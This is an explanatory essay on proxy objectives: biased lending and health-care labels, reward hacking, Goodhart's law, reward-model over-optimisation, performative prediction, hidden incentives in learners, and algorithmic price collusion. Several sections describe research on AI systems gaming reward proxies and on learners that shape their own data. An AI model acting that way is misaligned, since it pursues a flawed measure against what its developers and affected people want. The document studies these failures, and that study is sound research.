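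Loan officers can make the same kind of mistake when their employer judges them on a proxy. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a high-cost British lender where chance largely decided which examiner handled an application. The firm cared most about long-run profit but evaluated its examiners on a short-run measure. Among applicants who had only just qualified for a loan, immigrants and older people brought the firm more long-run profit than the others. The examiners had therefore set the bar too high for these groups, and the firm lost profitable customers. The short-run measure showed no sign of bias, so the examiners were choosing well by the standard used to evaluate them.

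### A proxy label in health care

In the best-known case of a harmful proxy label, American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for extra-care programmes. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs, because costs were easy to measure and sick people usually cost more.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that the model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. So at the same risk score, Black patients were sicker. Around the score at which the hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme,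 Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of flagged patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The model did not use race as an input. To check that the label was responsible for the bias, the researchers trained new models on the same inputs with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. A label that combined cost and health reduced the bias by 84%. A bigger model or data from more patients would have improved the predictions of cost, but the hospital would still have passed over many of the sickest people.

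### Selective labels

A lender only learns whether someone repays if it lends to them, so it never discovers some of its mistakes, such as rejecting people who would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a credit model includes occupation and estimates that taxi drivers have a 25% risk of default when the true figure is 10%. With the earlier example's cut-off of 16.7%, the lender refuses them all and gives up an average profit of 4.8 per loan. The table therefore gains no records of taxi drivers repaying, so later models will probably make the same mistake. Now suppose the model estimates a 10% risk for florists when the true figure is 25%. The lender approves them and loses an average of 6 per loan, but within two years the table contains plenty of florists who defaulted, and retraining corrects the estimate.

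Testing on held-back rows doesn't reveal the problem, because those rows also describe people who got loans. Having a few taxi drivers in the table might not help much either. If a loan officer approved them after a reassuring phone call, they are probably safer than the taxi drivers she refused. FICO makes a similar argument about consumers with thin files.

The direct remedy is for the lender to approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If their true risk is 25%, then 500 such loans cost about 3,000, as much as the lender earns on 250 repaid loans. Prices create a similar gap because a lender's past pricing policy biases its data on how customers respond to offers, as *A Causal Perspective on Loan Pricing* (2023) explains. A lender that always quoted risky customers a high rate cannot tell from its records how many would have accepted a lower one.

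### Reward hacking

A system that learns from rewards can score well on its stated objective in ways its designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. In one well-known case, a program trained on the points in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonuses instead of following the course. Language models do this too, but the mathematics is easier to follow in small examples.

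Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a stricter definition. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no two fixed choices of rooms conflict in this way.

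Even that second proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 by the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the whole house with probability 0.45, and otherwise doing nothing, scores only 0.9 on average by the proxy but is worth 1.35 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy just as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

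Almost every practical objective is hackable under this definition, so developers cannot use it to predict which systems will misbehave. For a hackable objective, a harmful change of policy exists, but training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is conservative. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed rewards and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

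A small error in a reward can produce the worst possible behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a system with three states. It starts in an ordinary state with no reward, passes through an unpleasant one with a reward of −1, and reaches a valuable goal before returning to the start. If the goal is worth 20 and leaving the ordinary state takes 100 steps on average, a full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

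Suppose the designer gives the unpleasant state a reward of +1 because it leads to the goal. Under this proxy reward, staying there forever earns 1 per step, while completing the cycle earns only about 0.21. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Rewards learned from people's choices can contain this error, because people often choose things for what they lead to. The theorem covers only the three-state example, although Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to occur more widely.

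### Goodhart's law with normal errors

Charles Goodhart proposed Goodhart's law in 1975, for monetary policy. A simple model of selection shows how optimising a proxy hard can make it stop tracking what people want.

Let V be the true value of an option and X the error in measuring it, so that the proxy is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. U then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. An option in the top 0.1% by proxy is at least 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so its proxy value is at least 3.09 × 1.41, or 4.4. Its expected true value is only half its proxy value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With both means at 0, it is

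E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The fraction is 1/2 here because the two variances are equal. The top 0.1% of options by proxy value have an average proxy value of about 4.8 and an average true value of 2.4. If people could select the top 0.1% by true value instead, the average true value would be 3.4.

On average, the chosen option's proxy score is therefore twice its true value, but choosing by the proxy is still much better than choosing at random, which gives an average true value of 0. Stricter selection keeps raising the true value, although the proxy becomes worse at distinguishing between the remaining options. Its correlation with true value is 0.71 across all options but only about 0.25 within the top 0.1%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal errors this correlation goes to zero as selection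 becomes stricter, but extremely slowly.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if the measurement is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Suppose V is still standard normal, but the proxy is exact for 999 options in every 1,000 and adds 100 to the remaining one, perhaps because a clerk misplaced a decimal point. A tenth of the top 1% by proxy are then mistakes and the rest are excellent options, so the average true value is about 2.4. The top 0.1% consists almost entirely of mistakes, so its average true value is about 0, no better than choosing at random.

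In this example, a person could check every score above 10 by hand. Heavy-tailed distributions, whose tails shrink more slowly than any exponential curve, are harder to deal with because they produce extreme values at every scale. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, an error above 20 is only eight times rarer than one above 10. For a standard normal variable, a value above 4 is more than 40 times rarer than one above 3.

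When an option's proxy score is its true value plus an error, the tails of the two distributions determine how a very high score is likely to arise. If both are standard normal, a score of 4.4 is over 100 times as likely to come from 2.2 of value and 2.2 of error as from no value and 4.4 of error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is normal, a huge score most likely comes from one huge error on an ordinary option. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in such cases the expected true value of options scoring above a threshold falls back to that of a random option as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit. Both proofs assume that error and value are independent.

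Selecting more strictly on a proxy can harm the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. They find the strong kind when the proxy's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value, and estimate that the harm can begin under mild selection. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, their rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than the top 49%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this approach to errors that depend on the true value, as they usually do in practice.

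These results are less worrying for a lender that approves 60% of its applicants than for a system that searches millions of options for the highest score, because the lender is not very selective. For any system, how quickly larger errors become rarer matters at least as much as the average size of the error.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a system is optimised more and more for a proxy. Their proxy was a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use such models to train language models. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on answer pairs that it had labelled, optimised language models against these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

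One method they tested is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. To compare different amounts of optimisation they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it equals ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score follows

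R(d) = d(α − βd).

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5 and falls back to 0 at d = 5. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed that it held for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, and a larger language model did not make it worse. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Comparing only two sizes gives limited evidence, but it counts against the idea that a bigger system will automatically exploit a flawed objective more.

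The independent normal errors in the earlier example cannot explain the downturn, since they only make the gains smaller. Gao and colleagues attribute the proxy's failure mostly to answers unlike those in its training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

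### Why the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the same pattern with geometry. It represents a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. Training moves the policy through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

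In a simplified example, a lender's pricing algorithm controls the number of loans, x, and the level of penalty fees, y. Demand limits x to 1 and the law limits y to 5. The algorithm is trained to maximise this year's revenue, x + y, as a proxy for the long-run profit the lender wants, which is 3x − y because fees drive customers away. Starting from zero, training raises x and y together until both reach 1, where revenue and long-run profit are both 2. The number of loans can't rise any further, so training then raises only the fees. At y = 5, revenue has reached 6 and long-run profit has fallen to −2.

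Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training. Each reward is represented by an arrow, here (1, 1) for the proxy and (3, −1) for the true reward. The designer must supply an upper bound θ on the angle between them. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. The angle in the example is 63°, and setting θ to that value gives a threshold of 1.26. The gain is 1.41 on the first stretch and 1 along the face, so training stops at x = 1 and y = 1, the best point on its path. If the lender had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 40°, the threshold would have been 0.91 and training would have continued to the worst point.

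The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 trials on small artificial problems. The stopping rule, given a correct bound, prevented this every time. But it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of problem, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the bound could start to fall.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to the amount of preference data. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. They tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, finding each proxy's best gold score on 128 held-out prompts. The formula fitted well, although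 for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. Additional data bring slowly diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

### Does optimisation need a limit set in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training a general-purpose AI never satisfies its objective perfectly, and that the objective never captures everything the developers want. Whether the resulting gap becomes harmful under strong optimisation depends on how likely very large gaps are, which nobody can measure without a mathematical description of the true goal. Developers therefore cannot know in advance how much optimisation is too much. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting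 the model's capacity.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes provably tends towards catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting capability to the right degree avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. But they point out that most known reward hacking is benign and that developers can usually fix it by changing the objective.

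The argument from Maier and colleagues is too strong as a general claim. They call the harmful regime a "plausible default", which is weaker than a proof, and the evidence on tails is mixed. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, though they doubt that error and value are independent in practice. More importantly, a developer often doesn't need to know in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both found that point by scoring the system at successive stages with a separate judge. A lender could do the same by tracking long-run profit on a sample of loans and returning to an earlier model if profit started to fall.

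Constraints can also help. In the pricing example, capping fees at 1 would hold the policy at x = 1 and y = 1, so long-run profit would stay at 2 instead of falling to −2, however long training continued. The lender could still earn more, 3, with no fees. It would need to know that fees were the problem, but not the exact true reward.

These checks work only if someone can measure the real aim, or something much closer to it than the proxy, before the harm becomes irreversible. The gold judges in the experiments were themselves models, so nobody measured what people wanted there either. Testing on held-back loans with the same 90-day label cannot show that the label is wrong, and the hospital algorithm accurately predicted costs, the measure its developers had chosen. Lifetime profit takes years to observe, and predictions can change the outcomes they are meant to forecast. The case for setting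 a limit in advance is therefore strongest for powerful systems whose first serious failure might be impossible to undo.

The argument is weaker for an ordinary credit model. The three-parameter formula quickly reaches the lowest possible loss, and then there is no further optimisation to limit. Stopping earlier would not help Cara either, because the label does not measure her welfare. To help her, the lender would have to find out how its borrowers were doing, for instance by surveying a few hundred of them each year, and then change the label or the lending rule.

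## Can a narrow system raise its score by changing the world?

A credit model's scores affect who gets a loan and at what interest rate, and a pricing algorithm's prices affect what competitors charge next. Both systems therefore help produce the data they later learn from, which can open up strategies their designers did not intend. A predictive system might make people easier to predict, and a pricing system might learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Whether training finds such strategies depends a good deal on how developers set it up.

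### Scores that cause defaults

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. In their first example, a bank judges an applicant to be high-risk and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Suppose a lender used to charge everyone the same low interest rate, and 10% of a group of similar borrowers defaulted. The lender now sets interest according to a risk score, so that the group's true default rate is 0.10 + 0.5 times its score. The first model, trained on the old records, gives the group a score of 0.10. The interest rate goes up a little and 15% default. Retraining on these records raises the score to 0.15, the interest rate goes up again, and 17.5% default. The next model's score is 0.175. Each round halves the score's distance from 0.20, where it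 equals the default rate. At that point, half of the defaults happen only because of the score.

The lender's usual tests would not reveal this, because a score of 0.20 matches the default rate both in the held-back rows and among next year's borrowers. As with refused applicants, the lender would need a random sample, this time of borrowers offered the old interest rate.

Acting on a prediction can also make it false. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a medical case in which patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Giving them less care because of the prediction would have removed the reason for their low risk.

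### Stable models and best models

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the population that results when a decision-maker uses a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss on that population:

PR(θ) = average of the loss ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

θ appears twice in this formula because it determines both the model's predictions and the people they are about. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data the first model produces, so retraining on that data gives back the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each model judged on its own population.

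In the loan example, the stable score is 0.20, and its average log loss in use is 0.50. A score of 0.10 has a lower loss, 0.43, even though it is wrong, since 15% of borrowers then default. The lowest possible loss is about 0.42, at a score of 0.054, when 12.7% default. The model with the lowest loss therefore understates the risk by more than half. Its loss is low because cheaper loans lead to fewer defaults, and rare outcomes are easier to predict.

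This benefits the borrowers, but in other cases it could harm them. Perdomo and colleagues use a different example, in which an outcome is more likely for one group than for another and predicting a difference widens it. Suppose the underlying chances are 70% and 30%, and each real chance moves further from 50% by a fifth of the predicted distance from 50%. The stable model then predicts 75% and 25%, and both predictions are correct. The optimal model, under squared error, predicts about 83% and 17%, while the true rates are about 77% and 23%. A lender here would reduce its squared error by exaggerating the risk of its riskier customers, which would push more of them into default.

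### When retraining settles

Retraining converged in the loan example because each extra point of score added only half a point to the default rate. If it had added a full point, the score would have climbed from 0.10 to 0.20 to 0.30 and so on until everyone defaulted.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their condition uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the population can shift for a given change in the model's parameters, γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so this bound is one half, which matches the halving in each round.

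When any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 whenever it is lower, so successive models alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast could behave a bit like this if every driver avoided the roads where it predicted a jam.

The same theory covers applicants who adjust their own data. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants lower a changeable input, such as the number of open credit lines, by ε times the model's weight on it. If ε were 0.1 and the weight on credit use were 2, the borrower from the first worked example would cut her credit use from 90% to 70%, perhaps by getting another card. Her predicted risk would fall from 45% to 35%, although she would be no more likely to repay. Retraining also settles in this case if applicants respond weakly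 enough.

Perdomo and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, the distance between the stable and optimal parameters is at most proportional to ε, so the two are close if predictions have little effect on people. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods for minimising the performative risk directly. A lender using such a method would be training its model to take advantage of its influence on borrowers.

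Ordinary retraining doesn't teach a system to improve its results by changing the world. As the lender's score rose from 0.10 to 0.15 to 0.20, its loss in use rose too, from 0.43 to 0.47 to 0.50. The lender's model causes defaults, but training never favoured causing them, because each round treats the table of borrowers as fixed and finds the parameters that fit it best, without counting the defaults a lower score would have prevented.

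### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues studied when a learner would exploit this kind of influence. They call any change that a system causes in its own future inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". Their main example is a news recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by learning more about its users, or by changing who its users are and what they like in ways that make them easier to predict.

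In their terminology, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance, whether or not the system has any motive. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the behaviour is too hard to learn. In the loan example, an incentive to understate the risk is present, but ordinary retraining hides it.

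Developers often rely on this kind of hiding without realising it. One common method is to train offline, on a fixed set of past records. Another is to make the learner myopic by training it only on the immediate loss or reward. Changing the data can only help with later cases, so a myopic learner should gain nothing from it. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests of whether this protection holds when other parts of the training process change.

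### Predicting two numbers

In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 on the next step, and therefore perfectly predictable.

Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts 0 for both has an expected squared error of 2 per step, 1 for each number. A learner that predicts just over 0.5 for the first number raises its expected error on that number to about 1.25 but has no error on the second, so its total is about 1.25. The learner fails the test if it makes its first prediction worse to reduce its total error.

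Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the task. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters, and randomly alters the settings. The loss function stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed the test.

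Gradient descent never links a high prediction now to a smaller error later, but the outer loop compares learners after the error has fallen. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 has a smaller error by then, so the outer loop copies it. Failure was more likely with larger populations and shorter intervals between comparisons.

### Playing against a past self

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. The learner plays against its own previous move, and the rewards are as follows.

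| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward on the current step but reduces the reward on the next step by 1. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so training should count only the current reward. The intended behaviour in this test is to defect, because a learner that cooperates is giving up current reward for a future benefit that training was meant to ignore.

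The learners again passed without an outer loop and often failed with population-based training. They sometimes failed even when the outer loop compared them after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also responds to a correlation between cooperation and reward. A learner that has been cooperating for a while gets 0 per step, while one that has been defecting gets −0.5. Copying the higher scorer therefore spreads cooperation, even though any learner could immediately get more reward by switching to defection.

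To separate the two explanations, they tried an outer loop that directly maximised total reward over several steps. It produced cooperation only when it looked at more than one step. They also tried Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method, with no outer loop and a discount factor of 0. In 10 of 30 runs it cooperated most of the time, apparently because of the same correlation. This result depended on particular starting conditions, and without them the learner always defected.

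The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the task after every step. Any later benefit from a learner's action in one copy then goes to the next learner placed there, so it no longer helps the first learner in the comparison. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared at every step, where cooperation still reached 20%.

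A lender could create the same problem by accident. Suppose it runs separate credit models in twenty regions, retrains each on its own region's records, and every year copies the models with the lowest prediction loss into the regions with the highest. A model that understates risk leads to cheaper loans, and so to fewer defaults. This tends to lower its loss in use, so the lender will tend to copy it, even though the objective is unchanged and each model trains only on past borrowers. The lender would need to look at the whole procedure, including how its staff choose between models, to know which behaviour it is selecting.

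### Recommenders

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users came back more often if they were interested in what they saw. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks.

With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change than an ordinary recommender of the same accuracy, but below 60% it caused less. A single type of user typically dominated the platform after a few hundred steps. Context swapping did not help, probably because the copies of the platform became so different that a recommender that suited one no longer suited another.

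The simulation shows that the choice of training method can increase a recommender's effect on its users, but the researchers had built such an effect into the simulated world. Evidence from real services is much less direct. Krueger and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that a recommender's suggestions narrowed over time. They also cite Facebook's own 2015 research, which found that the news feed algorithm affected how similar people's posts were almost as much as their choice of friends did. A third study, by Flaxman and Goel, found that among 50,000 American internet users, greater use of social media and search engines was associated with both more exposure to opposing views and greater ideological distance between users.

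These findings are compatible with recommenders that change their users, but don't show that training favoured such changes because they made clicks easier to predict. People also choose what to read, and a recommender that follows their clicks could narrow its suggestions without a hidden incentive. A better test would compare two versions of the same service that differ only in whether training or model selection takes later user behaviour into account. Krueger and colleagues say they do not hold hidden incentives mainly responsible for filter bubbles or fake news.

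### Pricing programs that learn

Pricing algorithms trained by reinforcement learning are usually designed to take later profits into account. The unintended strategy they can learn is collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level instead of undercutting each other.

Suppose two lenders compete for the same borrowers, and each can charge a high or a low interest rate. Each lender's profit in a given period depends on both rates.

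| Lender's own rate | Profit if the rival's rate is high | Profit if the rival's rate is low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 2 |
| Low | 14 | 5 |

In a single period, a lender always earns more by charging the low rate, so both lenders charge it and earn 5 each. Over many periods, a high rate can be worth keeping if the rival reacts to cuts. Suppose the rival answers any cut by charging the low rate for one period and then returns to the high rate. With a discount factor of 0.95, a lender that cuts its rate earns 14 + 5 × 0.95 = 18.75 over the two periods. If it keeps the high rate, it earns 10 + 10 × 0.95 = 19.5, so cutting would leave it 0.75 worse off.

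Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn such a strategy without instructions. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each combination of a situation s and an action a. In their experiments the situation is the recent prices of all the firms, and the action is the program's next price. The entry estimates the total discounted profit from choosing that price and then acting as well as possible. After each period the program updates one entry:

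new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. If the old entry is 150, the profit is 10 and the best entry in the next situation is 160, then with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95 the new entry is 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × (10 + 0.95 × 160), or 151.2. The program usually picks the price with the highest entry but sometimes picks one at random to gather information about the others.

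The programs competed in simulated markets where the cheaper firm sells more but does not take every customer. They had no prior knowledge of the market and no way to communicate except through their prices. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. Prices typically ended somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Economists call this response a punishment, meaning only that it makes the original cut unprofitable. Adding firms weakened the effect, but prices stayed high with three or four competitors. They also stayed high when costs differed or demand varied at random.

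Learning took hundreds of thousands of periods because Q-learning updates only one entry at a time and has to visit each entry repeatedly. With two firms and 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, puts the time to convergence at about a million periods, or more than a century if prices changed every hour.

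### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden breaks in how each station set its prices. Stations might adopt software for reasons connected with their profits, which would distort a simple comparison. So they predicted each station's adoption from adoption decisions at its brand's headquarters, which are less likely to be reactions to conditions at any one station.

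In a 2020 version of the research, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, and only at stations with local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. Frick notes that the increase came gradually, over about two years.

A better demand forecast would presumably help a station whether or not its rival had one too, so the fact that lone adopters gained nothing is some evidence that the programs affect each other. It doesn't show that the programs learned to punish price cuts. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and the software may follow rules that people wrote. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a shorter article on the same research, discusses "hub and spoke" coordination, in which competitors that buy from the same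 software supplier coordinate through it. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) argues that such field studies cannot separate collusion from the effects of better pricing models, because firms may introduce both together.

The timing is awkward as well. Two years of hourly prices is about 17,500 periods, far fewer than Q-learning needed in the simulations.

### Learned strategy or incomplete exploration?

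High prices in a simulation could also mean that the programs have failed to learn. If a lender in the example above always charges the high rate, whatever its rival does, the rival could earn 14 in every period by undercutting it. Two programs that charge the high rate forever because neither discovers this are making a profitable mistake. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms held back output even when they were myopic and had no memory. Those firms could not have been responding to past price cuts, yet they held back even more than programs with memory and foresight.

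Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that this kind of mistake can happen in standard Q-learning. Suppose both lenders' tables start with all zeros and both lenders happen to choose the high rate. Each earns 10, so with α = 0.1 its entry for the high rate rises to 1 while its entry for the low rate stays at 0. If both keep choosing the high rate until experimentation ends, each program will stick to it because that entry is larger. Neither will have learned that undercutting pays 14, because neither will have tried it.

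Chica and colleagues derive an explicit lower bound, above zero, on the probability of this. However, the bound counts only the single sequence of events in which every firm charges the high price throughout experimentation, so it is a poor guide to how often lock-in occurs in practice. The proof works equally well for the competitive price, and chance during experimentation decides which price the firms end up with. Depending on what the table contains when experimentation ends, the same learning rule can also produce strategies that do punish price cuts. Chica and colleagues show that some of these are true equilibria if firms care enough about future profits.

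Frick tested directly for punishment, using programs that learn by a newer method called soft actor-critic. This method replaces the table with neural networks, so each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices. After 50,000 periods, Frick stopped both programs from learning and forced one to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most against the rival's last price. If the cut raised that program's profits over the following periods, punishment was not protecting the high price.

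Profits averaged about 30% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The price cut was unprofitable in 36% of the tests. In those cases the rival matched the cut, and both programs then gradually raised their prices again. Most cuts were profitable, but the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent. At one price change per hour, 50,000 periods would take almost six years.

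The 36% needs careful interpretation, because a price cut can also be unprofitable when prices are already too low for it to gain anything. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, cuts were unprofitable in 41% of the tests. The pattern of matching and recovery is therefore stronger evidence of a learned strategy than the percentage. Passing the test was also only weakly correlated with high profits (0.20), which suggests that much of the extra profit had another cause.

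Results vary a great deal between learning methods. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) found that table-based Q-learning tended to collude, while two methods based on neural networks, one of them proximal policy optimisation (PPO), generally settled closer to competitive prices. Frick also tested PPO and saw profits rise more than 80% of the way to the monopoly level within about 5,000 periods, although the programs charged high prices regardless of what the rival did. Both papers simulated similar markets, so the disagreement probably comes from details of the set-up, and it is a reason not to generalise from any one algorithm.

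Grondin and colleagues find a similar dependence on settings. Earlier experiments mostly gave every firm the same learning rate and exploration schedule. When these differ between firms, it becomes hard for all of them to earn more than the competitive profit. Grondin and colleagues could restore high prices by using more sophisticated programs that also learned to model their competitors. Real firms are unlikely to choose identical settings unless they buy from the same supplier, which makes the hub-and-spoke possibility more important.

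*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can arise without either punishment or a failure to learn. In its model, one seller deploys a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned. A second seller then picks a strategy that does reasonably well against it, possibly one that ignores the first seller's prices.

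As a simplified case, suppose two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make, buyers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. The second seller charges 1 on a random 60% of days and 0.5 on the rest. The first seller can charge just under 0.5 and always win the sale, earning about 0.5 a day, or charge just under 1 and win 60% of the time, earning about 0.6 a day. Its algorithm will learn to charge just under 1. Buyers then pay about 0.8 on average, although competition should have brought the price close to 0. The first seller is responding correctly to the prices it faces, and the second earns 0.2 a day without ever reacting to a price cut.

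Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, in their full model, both sellers earn at least a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue. For some pairs of strategies, neither seller could do better by switching to another algorithm.

Some simulated programs charge high prices because they have learned to respond to price cuts in a way that makes cutting unprofitable, while others do so because they never explored undercutting. More experimentation with low prices would help where programs had overlooked undercutting, but it would do much less where undercutting really is unprofitable. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, which these programs don't make. A new rule against algorithms that punish price cuts would still allow the two sellers in the last example to charge an average of 0.8.

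## Does a trained system want what it was trained on?

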